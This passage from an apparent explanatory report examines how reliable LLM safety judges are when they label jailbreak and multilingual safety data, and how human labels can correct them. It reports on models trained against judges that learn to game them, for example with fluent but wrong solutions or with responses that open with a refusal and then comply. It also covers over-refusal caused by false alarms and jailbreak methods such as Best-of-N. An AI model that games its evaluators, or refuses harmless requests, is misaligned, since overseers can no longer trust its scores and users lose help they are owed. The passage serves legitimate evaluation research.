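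The judges disagreed about advice because they applied different rules. Translation wasn't the cause, since they disagreed just as much in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it in regulated fields. GPT-4o mini, which had written the answers, gave all of them the same label in every language, presumably "safe". A vote among such judges can't resolve the disagreement, because the developer hasn't told them which rule to apply.

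Language made more difference for the violent requests, where the judges' agreement on safety fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled a piece of advice safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because the translation lacked a warning, although the English version lacked one too. The study has no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

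### What a single label leaves out

People disagree about safety too. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. Removing 19 careless raters left 104 ratings of each conversation. The majority's label differed from that of the company's safety experts in 34% of cases, usually because the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Two pipelines could therefore produce quite different training data from these conversations, depending on whose labels their judges had learned to imitate.

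A majority label also treats a 53–51 vote the same as a unanimous one. Averages lose information in a similar way. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women gave it the same average rating for offensiveness, but the men's ratings were all low or middling, while two of the women found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive.

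Some disagreement among raters is error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that some DICES raters judged the whole conversation when the task was to judge the chatbot's last reply. Developers should therefore ask raters to briefly explain their ratings, to help distinguish misunderstandings from differences in values.

People also disagree about whether a model should reflect their values. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries to rate the importance of different model qualities from 0 to 100. Qualities such as factuality and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89. Matching the participant's own values averaged 54, and the answers varied widely.

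### Can a judge imitate different viewpoints?

A developer can test whether a judge fits the people it is meant to replace. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, calculate alpha for three human labels per item, swap one of the three for the model's label, and calculate it again. With their default settings, the model passes if they can be 95% confident that

$$R_{\text{mixed}} + 0.1\,(1 - R_{\text{human}}) > R_{\text{human}}$$

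where $R_{\text{human}}$ is the agreement among people and $R_{\text{mixed}}$ is the agreement after the swap. Human agreement on DICES was only 0.20, so the allowance is 0.08 and the mixed figure has to stay above 0.12. Four of the 11 models tested passed when each used its best prompt. The researchers then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Three of the four models failed for Latinx raters, and only Gemma 3 12B passed for every group.

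Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether developers can fix this by telling the judge whose view to take, using 23 open models on three tasks, including rating how offensive Reddit comments are. Without such an instruction, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. For chat models, adding a profile such as "woman" or "Black" made almost no difference on average, with gains for some groups and losses for others. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's offensiveness ratings differed from the overall average and how far the profile moved the chat models' ratings.

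| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated the differences that existed and showed one for women where there was none. On this task, the models' ratings were further from those of Black, Asian and female raters with the profiles than without them.

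Newer commercial models have the same weakness. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) used GPT-5.2 with profiles to estimate how offensive different age groups find such comments. The estimated range contained the group's real average only 13.3% of the time. Correcting the model's estimates with a small number of human labels raised this to 95%.

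*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) lists conflicting results on whose judgements models match, including work by Movva and colleagues that found no clear pattern for GPT-4 on DICES. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to use profiles to imitate individuals had mixed or negative results. The profile experiments described here used English text and groups defined by traits such as age and race. They did not ask a judge to take the view of someone from another country, which many developers would need.

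### One request through the whole pipeline

An English dataset might label the question "How do I brew beer at home?" harmless so that models learn to answer it. If a developer translates the dataset for users in a country that bans alcohol, the question becomes a request for help with a crime.

| Step | Possible error | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The translator picks a verb that also means making tea | The prompt no longer raises the issue |
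| Generating prompts | The model writes variants about hops and beer kits, which nobody there can buy | The data misses the local drink that people really make |
| Generating answers | The answer says that brewing for personal use is legal | The model learns false legal advice |
| Judging | The guard model has no category for alcohol and approves the answer | The pair rewards helping with a crime |
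| Judging with a national profile | The judge exaggerates local views and flags a recipe with vinegar | The model learns to refuse harmless cooking questions |

If translation, generation and judging each handled 90% of such examples correctly, and their errors were independent, only 73% would be correct, leaving about 650 wrong examples in a set of 2,400. These could all be fluent and well formatted, and a final test that used the same translator and judge would probably miss the same errors.

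More careful labelling would solve only part of the problem, because the developer has to choose a policy first. The model could refuse, explain the local law, or answer in full because many speakers of the language live abroad. Laws differ by country, and one language may be spoken in several countries, so each label should record the country as well as the language.

### The human work to buy first

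A small developer still has good reason to automate. Few companies could pay people to write thousands of examples in Telugu, and a model with no safety training in Telugu may be worse than one with imperfect training. But if nobody on the team reads the language, the developer will see only the automatic scores, and those were misleading for Tamil.

Developers should first pay for a few hours with fluent speakers who know the country, because the translator, the generator and the judge all depend on their decisions. These speakers can list local harms, write a few dozen prompts about them and advise on disputed cases such as the beer question. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour, so ten hours from each of three people would cost £270 at that rate. A local lawyer would charge much more but may be needed for only a few questions.

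Next, the same people could check about 20 translations of harmful and harmless prompts, which the translator would then use as examples. Ge and colleagues had annotators choose a machine translation or write their own, then vote on the best. For Malay, only two of the 20 winning translations came from a model, mainly because the annotators preferred colloquial spellings.

After that, the developer should pay several people to label a sample of the pipeline's output in the target language, and keep every vote. A random sample is a reasonable start. In the offensiveness test by Mehrotra and colleagues, random sampling gave an average error of 3.9 percentage points across age groups, compared with 6.0 when they directed more labels to the groups the model got most wrong. Targeting helped slightly with people over 50, the hardest group, so it makes sense mainly when the developer is worried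 about one particular group. If the developer can't find anyone to read the output, it has little basis for trusting the pipeline and should avoid offering medical, legal or financial advice in that language.

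## How accurate are the judges that replace human labellers?

Developers can't read all of a pipeline's output, so a judge labels most of the data. The same judge often scores the finished model too, so its mistakes affect both training and the final test. If it always misses dangerous medical advice given in a caring tone, for example, that advice won't count as a failure in either.

A judge can also flag harmless answers. In the training data, these false alarms train the model to refuse requests it should answer. In the test, they make a helpful model look unsafe and favour one that refuses more. A single accuracy figure combines false alarms with missed unsafe responses, while sensitivity and specificity measure them separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it passes.

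### Near-perfect agreement and near-random guessing

The judge in ARES looks very accurate. Liang and colleagues had three security researchers label 100 random responses from the stage in which ARES searches for weaknesses. The researchers agreed with all of the judge's "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% of the "safe" labels and 97% of the "unsafe" ones.

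*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its researchers attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, using five methods that ranged from simply asking to automated searches for a wording that works. People then rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these ratings with the labels of four judges: Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier.

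On a sample of half harmful and half harmless responses, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as both 53% and 57%. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the topic. Changing the cut-off for "harmful" would not have fixed the low accuracy. Given one harmful and one harmless response from Llama, JailJudge scored the harmful one higher only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

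Both results can be true because the two studies gave their judges very different responses. People in the March study labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers left out the rest because most were obvious refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget, but this also removed the easy cases. If a judge correctly labelled all of 900 plain refusals and 54% of 100 responses of the kind StrongREJECT flags, its overall accuracy would be 95.4%.

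The two studies also defined unsafe responses differently. ARES counts anything short of a complete refusal as unsafe, while the March study counts a response as harmless if it seems to engage but gives incomplete information or changes the subject. A judge that flags such a response is right under the ARES rule and wrong under the March study's. The ARES rule is easier to apply, which probably explains much of the 96%.

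The March study mainly measures false alarms. StrongREJECT had flagged every response in the sample, but 5,205 (78%) were harmless and only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. The paper's text reverses these percentages, probably by mistake, since the counts fit its statement that low ratings were more common than high ones. The study doesn't measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had passed.

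The way some of the attacks work partly explains why there are so many false alarms. One of them, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, 10,000 harmless responses will produce about ten false alarms. In one of the paper's comparisons, correcting for the judge's false alarms moved Best-of-N from the strongest attack to the weakest.

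The same risk applies to an adaptive pipeline that generates thousands of prompts and keeps those whose answers the judge flags. If most of the flags are wrong, most of the "failures" in the training data will be acceptable answers, and the model will learn to refuse more than it should.

### What happens when people check both kinds of label

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gives a more complete picture of the judge's accuracy because a person checked the responses the judge had passed as well as those it had flagged. The study tested AI agents with and without memory of earlier tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 855 responses in each condition.

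| Agent | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 4 of 83 (4.8%) | 35 of 772 (4.5%) |
| With memory | 2 of 177 (1.1%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |

This judge missed very little, but its false-alarm rate more than tripled when the agent had a memory. A developer who had checked the judge only on the agent without memory would have expected about 31 false alarms on the agent with memory, but there were 112.

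People find some of these cases hard too. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 responses, many chosen because automatic judges had disagreed on them, and called 108 ambiguous. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (about 78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (about 77%). Both rates are much better than guessing, though much lower than the agreement in ARES.

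### Judges that disagree about which model is safest

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *MultiBreak*, published in May, that a judge's errors don't affect every model equally, so even a small error can matter. They built 10,389 attacks of two to six conversational turns each, tried them on five models, and had four judges score the answers. The table shows the attack success rate on the first attempt.

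| Model attacked | Llama Guard | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 75.2% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 58.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 68.0% | 59.3% |

The two newer judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, differ by about 30 points on DeepSeek and Qwen but by only 4 on Gemini. The older two, Llama Guard and GPT-4o mini, differ by 57 points on DeepSeek, which Llama Guard rates the least safe of the five models and GPT-4o mini rates the safest. Most of the safety gains in the ARES and Self-MOA studies are smaller than these gaps, so a developer comparing two models should use the same judge for both, and preferably repeat the comparison with another judge.

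Neither of the older judges is reliably better when compared against human labels. On DeepSeek's answers, the GPT judge agreed with people only 13% of the time. It raised no false alarms, so every disagreement was harm it missed. On answers from Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, the same judge agreed with people about 90% of the time and did better than Llama Guard.

Llama Guard agreed with people on 77% of DeepSeek's answers. The GPT judge's results imply that people had labelled at least 87% of those answers harmful, so a program that flagged every answer would have agreed with them more often than Llama Guard did. Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the harmless answers, although that figure must come from few cases.

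Part of the disagreement is probably about policy. About a quarter of the MultiBreak attacks ask for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, law and finance. The judges that Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared also disagreed about such advice. Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern in DeepSeek's answers. Qwen3Guard and the GPT judge agreed on 91% of cases about financial theft but only 22% of those about unlicensed legal advice.

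MultiBreak also shows how a judge's errors can count twice. Llama Guard and GPT-4o mini helped select the dataset's attacks and then scored the models on them. An attack that got in because Llama Guard misclassified the answers is likely to get a high score from Llama Guard again. The two newer judges were not used for selection, so their scores are a fairer test.

### Why training against a judge makes it less accurate

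The judges in these comparisons labelled responses from models that had not been trained on the judges' verdicts. Training a model on a judge's verdicts makes the problem worse, even if the judge never changes. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) relates this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 300 of 1,000 requests, and the judge catches 270 of them. Training penalises only the answers the judge catches, but it also removes some of the 30 missed ones, because similar answers tend to change together. If training removes 90% of the caught answers and half of the missed ones, the model now gives 42 harmful answers, of which the judge catches 27 and misses 15. The model is much safer, but the judge now misses 36% of harmful answers instead of 10%, so a sensitivity measured before training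 would be badly out of date.

Training against a judge can also lead a model to produce more of a certain kind of bad answer that the judge accepts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2022, using a second reward model as the measure of true quality. They found that optimising an imperfect score at first improves true quality and later harms it.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect in mathematics, where the right answers are known. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters attempted school-level problems and earned reward when a judge, without seeing the correct answer, accepted its solution. The table shows the results on 200 problems kept out of training, before and after 150 training steps.

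| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| The correct answers | – | 33% → 32% |

With the weakest judge, the model ended up getting almost every answer wrong, and the judge accepted every answer. Training on the correct answers did not noticeably help such a small model, but it did no harm, so the judges caused the large drops. The wrong answers they accepted were usually fluent solutions with a small mistake. In one, written by a larger model, every step is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

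### The same problem with safety judges

Safety has no answer key to check responses against, so similar failures are harder to detect. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (November 2026) made the most careful attempt to detect them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, using Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. For harmful requests, the reward was 1 minus that probability. They used two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, to track the results but not to train the models.

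The researchers first tested Jev on responses that people had labelled. They counted a label as confident if Jev was at least 93% sure. On 100 test items, such labels had been at least 95% accurate. Jev still confidently labelled 30 of 267 harmful responses (11%) as harmless, though it never confidently flagged a harmless one. Llama Guard 3 missed 10.9% of harmful responses and WildGuard missed 12.4%.

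According to Qwen3Guard, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell during training in all 11 runs, but the drop was larger than chance could explain in only seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% of responses to harmful prompts to 0.54%. Training against this judge therefore worked, although in most runs the harmful answers it confidently passed became a larger share of the remaining harm, as in the example of the 42 harmful answers. Adding a reward for helpfulness cut Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench from 28.7% to 1.7% in one run and 3.3% in another. On Qwen, though, the same recipe raised refusals on a hard set of harmless prompts from 18% to 27% in one run and 70% in the other. Without the helpfulness reward, the judge cost only about $2 per run.

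Rounding Jev's probability to 0 or 1 before using it as the reward raised the harm that Jev passed by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. The attack success rate on HarmBench did not reveal this, because it still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. A rounded reward gives GRPO less to learn from because more groups of responses have identical scores. All eight responses had the same score in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability. A developer who trains on a judge's scores should therefore use the probability if the judge provides one.

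Using WildGuard instead of Jev as the source of the reward produced a different warning sign. This matters because GR-SAP and many other pipelines rely on WildGuard. In one of two runs, the rate of harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed more than doubled, from 0.95% to 2.01%, as judged by gpt-oss. Most of these responses opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer who used it as the only check would have missed the problem. The pattern is plausible given an earlier experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

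No person checked the WildGuard result, and the human audit of Jev is a reason to be cautious about it. Two annotators labelled 200 responses from late in training. Only 13% of Jev's apparent confident misses, the responses it confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, had a final human label of "harmful". The judges used to track the training had therefore overstated the missed harm seven- to ninefold. The annotators often disagreed and never both labelled the same confident miss harmful, so much of what Jev "missed" may be borderline.

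Models that write attacks can also exploit a judge. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that an attacker rewarded only by a guard model's score can learn to draw out responses that the guard scores as harmful but that have little to do with the original request.

### Why several judges are worth less than they seem

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so taking a vote among several helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses, when independent errors would have given about 3. A developer who accepted a response only if both judges passed it would catch half of those misses, but about 6% of the harmful responses would still get through.

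A standard formula converts a panel of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to 300 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with each judge choosing the better response. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60, so the three together were equivalent to $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.6)$, or about 1.4, independent judges.

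| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority vote | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 65% | 69% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 68% | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 68% | 67% | 2.0 |
| All eleven | 67% | 71% | 3.1 |

Voting helped the small models but not the three strong ones, whose combined vote was less accurate than the three were individually, on average. A vote of all eleven judges was no more accurate than a typical strong model. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in PKU-SafeRLHF, because a wrong label counts against every judge that answers correctly. Even so, strong and weak judges shared fewer errors with each other than with judges of similar strength, which suggests that a small developer who wants a second opinion should choose a different kind of model rather than another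 of the same strength.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether a panel of judges beats the best single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with 100 human labels per item. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, but the panel beat every individual judge. Adding a new model family also helped more than giving an existing one a new prompt.

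A vote can also let weak judges overrule a good one. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used a committee of Qwen3.5 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, and all three agreed on only about 22% of responses. On the rest, the two small models could outvote the large one.

### Agreement is not accuracy

These correlations make the second judge in ARES a limited check on the labels. DeepSeek-V3.2's 97% to 98% agreement shows that the labels don't depend on one model's quirks, but agreement would be just as high if both models missed the same kind of harm. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 91% of them. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time.

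The March study found the same in safety, where its four judges were almost unanimous on some requests and consistently disagreed with people. When three of the judges were wrong, the fourth's accuracy could be as low as 17%, far below chance. Disagreement between judges is a useful sign that a response needs a closer look, but checking whether they are right when they agree requires labels from outside the group.

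The human labels in ARES are therefore much stronger evidence than the second judge, but they have limits. If half of the 100 responses were labelled "safe", finding no errors among those 50 is still compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%. The 100 responses also came from the model before its repair. Liang and colleagues used the judge again to score the repaired model, and they describe its remaining failures as more ambiguous. Having three people check 100 of the repaired model's responses would have given better evidence about the final safety scores.

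### Better instructions and stronger judges

If judges disagree because they follow different policies, a written definition of "unsafe" should help, though perhaps less than developers expect. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could use new information but seldom changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their default judgments. The GPT judge in MultiBreak had a detailed list of rules and still missed most of the harm in DeepSeek's answers. Some of those rules, such as one that excludes vague or very short answers, may have caused the misses.

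A developer can test whether a judge applies the developer's own policy by writing just ten or twenty responses that this policy treats differently from the usual one. A company whose model may discuss drug doses with nurses, for example, would include correct dosing advice. If the judge flags that advice despite the written rule, the developer needs to ask it simpler questions, such as those Mu and colleagues used, or choose a different judge.

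Stronger judges resist training pressure better. In Wang's experiment, larger judges from the same family accepted fewer bad answers, although judges of about the same size from different families varied widely. But stronger judges may not detect much more of the harm that weaker judges confidently miss. In the audit of Jev, people labelled ten confidently passed responses harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught at most one. Ten borderline cases are too few to settle the question, but they don't support replacing the human check with an expensive judge.

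A second judge was more useful on the responses Jev was unsure about. GPT-4o mini caught seven of the nine harmful responses in that group but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones, whereas GPT-5.6 flagged only 26%. The main benefit of paying for a stronger judge may therefore be fewer false alarms.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

People can replace the second judge and label only the responses on which the first judge has low confidence. At the 93% threshold, Jev would send them about 19% of responses, or 780 out of 4,000. This is a sensible way to use a small budget, but nobody would check the harmful responses that Jev passes with high confidence. Raising the threshold to 99% would reduce those misses from 11% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but people would then have to label 63% of all responses, or about 2,500.

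A cheaper way is to keep the lower threshold and reserve some of the human labels for a random sample of responses that the judge confidently passed. The sample should include responses from the model both before and after training, because training changes which mistakes are common. If the developer or the judge's supplier later updates the judge, the developer can reuse the same labelled responses to test it. When Jev moved to a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 stored items for 14 cents and found 29 confident misses, compared with 30 before.

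## How many human labels does a trustworthy check need?

Labelling responses by hand reveals a judge's mistakes. It also lets a developer correct the judge's score and estimate how far off the corrected score might still be. This correction requires a calibration set, meaning responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

The simplest correction dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. Suppose that a share $\theta$ of the responses is truly unsafe. The judge flags the unsafe responses that it catches, plus the safe ones that it gets wrong, so the share it flags is

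$$p = \text{Se}\cdot\theta + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

where Se is the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

### A reported 20% that is really about 7%

In *SARSteer*, for example, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a way to make models that take spoken input refuse harmful requests, and used a judge to score the answers. To check the judge, annotators labelled 500 responses from five models without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which model had answered.

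| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | 183 | 3 |
| People: safe | 43 | 271 |

The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe responses, a sensitivity of 98.4%, and passed 271 of 314 safe ones, a specificity of 86.3%. If it flags 20% of a model's responses, the corrected rate of unsafe responses is (0.200 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1), or 7.4%. Most of the flags are false alarms, because the judge flags 13.7% of safe responses and most responses are safe.

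### The error bar

The 7.4% is uncertain because both the judged responses and the calibration set are samples. Lee and colleagues combine these sources of error in one formula:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_{\text{safe}}} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_{\text{unsafe}}}}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that only the judge has labelled, and $m_{\text{safe}}$ and $m_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the calibration set. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. If a developer repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true rate. In simulations with 200 human labels, close to 95% of the corrected intervals contained the true rate, while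 intervals around the judge's raw score almost never did.

Suppose the judge from *SARSteer* flagged 20% of 4,000 responses. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the interval runs from 2.5% to 11.5%, which is wide for 500 human labels. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from not knowing the specificity exactly, so even running the judge on an unlimited number of responses would only narrow the margin from 4.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

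More labels on safe responses would help a little. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labelled safe responses and ten unsafe ones, estimating the judge's error rate on each group, and using those estimates to decide how to split the remaining labels. For this judge, their rule would put about 460 of the 500 labels on safe responses, which would narrow the margin to about 3.7 points. Because the true labels aren't known in advance, a developer can only do this with a source of responses that are likely to be safe or likely to be unsafe.

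### When the correction stops working

The correction relies on the judge making mistakes at the same rates in the calibration set and in the responses being scored. Training a model against the judge can break this assumption by lowering the judge's sensitivity. In this example, the judge's specificity is 0.98 throughout:

| | Judge's rate | Sensitivity | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 0.80 | 7.7% |
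| After training, sensitivity unchanged | 5% | 0.80 | 3.8% |
| After training, sensitivity lower | 5% | 0.50 | 6.3% |

If the sensitivity fell to 0.50 and the developer kept using the old figure, they would report that training had halved the rate of unsafe answers when the rate had fallen by less than a fifth. To measure the effect of a round of training against the judge, the developer therefore needs people to label new responses after that round.

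Specificity can change too. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* were responses that began with a clear refusal and then gave harmless related information, such as why the request was dangerous. Safety training can make such answers more common. False-alarm rates can also vary between tests. In the same paper, the judge flagged none of the answers that the model Kimi-Audio gave to 520 spoken requests from AdvBench. At a false-alarm rate of 13.7%, zero flags would be practically impossible, and the corrected unsafe share would be minus 16%. A negative share is a warning that the calibration set doesn't match the test.

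Lee and colleagues state the condition precisely. The share of responses that are truly unsafe may differ between the calibration set and the test. The probability that the judge flags an unsafe response must stay the same, and so must the probability that it flags a safe one. In practice, this means:

| What changes | Does the old calibration still work? |
|---|---|
| The new prompts draw more or fewer unsafe answers of the same kinds | Yes |
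| The calibration set deliberately includes extra unsafe responses, typical of those in the test | Yes |
| The topics, languages, lengths or styles of the responses change | Only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them |
| The model has trained against the judge | No, people must label new responses |
| The judge or its instructions change | No, but the new judge can relabel the same responses |

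A change of topics is easy to overlook because the judge stays the same. Suppose it catches 95% of unsafe answers about weapons but only 50% of unsafe medical advice. If 80% of the unsafe answers are about weapons, its sensitivity is 86%. If training removes most of the unsafe weapons answers, so that they make up 20% of the unsafe answers that remain, its sensitivity drops to 59%. Lee and colleagues propose measuring the error rates separately for each group of responses, correcting each group's score and then combining the results. This method needs enough human labels in every group.

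### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to label new responses anyway, they can take a random sample of the responses that the developer wants to score. This allows a different correction, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures how much the judge overcounts or undercounts in the labelled sample and subtracts that from the judge's overall rate:

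$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = p_{\text{rest}} - (p_{\text{sample}} - h_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $p_{\text{rest}}$ is the share of responses the judge flags among those that people did not label. In the labelled sample, the judge flags a share $p_{\text{sample}}$ and people find a share $h_{\text{sample}}$ unsafe. Suppose the judge flags 20% of the rest and 21% of the sample, and people find 7.8% of the sample unsafe. The judge overcounts by 21 − 7.8 = 13.2 points, so the estimate is 20 − 13.2 = 6.8%.

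This estimate trusts the judge's comparison completely. The judge flagged slightly more of the sample than of the rest, and PPI takes this to mean that the sample was a full point worse. With so many false alarms, the difference may be mostly noise. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$, which is near 1 for a very accurate judge and near 0 for a useless one:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = h_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

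With a judge as accurate as the one in *SARSteer*, the best weight here is about 0.32, and the estimate is 7.5%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples when people label a random sample of the same responses. Their formulas also show what a developer gains from using a judge at all. Suppose that 7.4% of responses are unsafe, that people label 500 at random, and that the judge alone labels another 4,000. The margins of error, in percentage points, are:

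| Method | Judge from *SARSteer* (sensitivity 98%, specificity 86%) | Judge with sensitivity 90%, specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±2.3 | ±2.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.7 | ±1.9 |
| PPI | ±3.2 | ±1.7 |
| PPI++ | ±2.0 | ±1.4 |

With the first judge, either simple correction gives a less precise estimate than counting the human labels alone. PPI++ does slightly better than the human labels alone, making the 500 labels as precise as about 690. The second judge misses more harm but raises far fewer false alarms, and this higher specificity matters most when unsafe responses are rare. With PPI++, the second judge makes the 500 labels as precise as about 1,270.

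Lee and colleagues found the same limitation in practice. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier test. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both when half of the responses are unsafe, and about 94% when 7.4% are.

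PPI requires the labelled responses to be a random sample of the ones being scored. When Lee and colleagues simulated a calibration set whose share of positive labels differed from the test set's, PPI gave biased results and Rogan-Gladen did not. So PPI++ is the better choice when people label a new random sample, while Rogan-Gladen suits a stored calibration set, provided the judge's error rates still apply.

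### Fifteen labels are a minimum for the software

Developers don't have to program these corrections themselves. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free Python package that applies PPI++ to a spreadsheet of scores. The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels. This cut-off is partly a judgement call, based loosely on simulations in which false positives were hardest to control at about that size and on earlier findings that PPI performs poorly with very few labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition. Developers should also adjust the judge's instructions on separate data, because otherwise they will tune the judge to the same responses used to find its mistakes.

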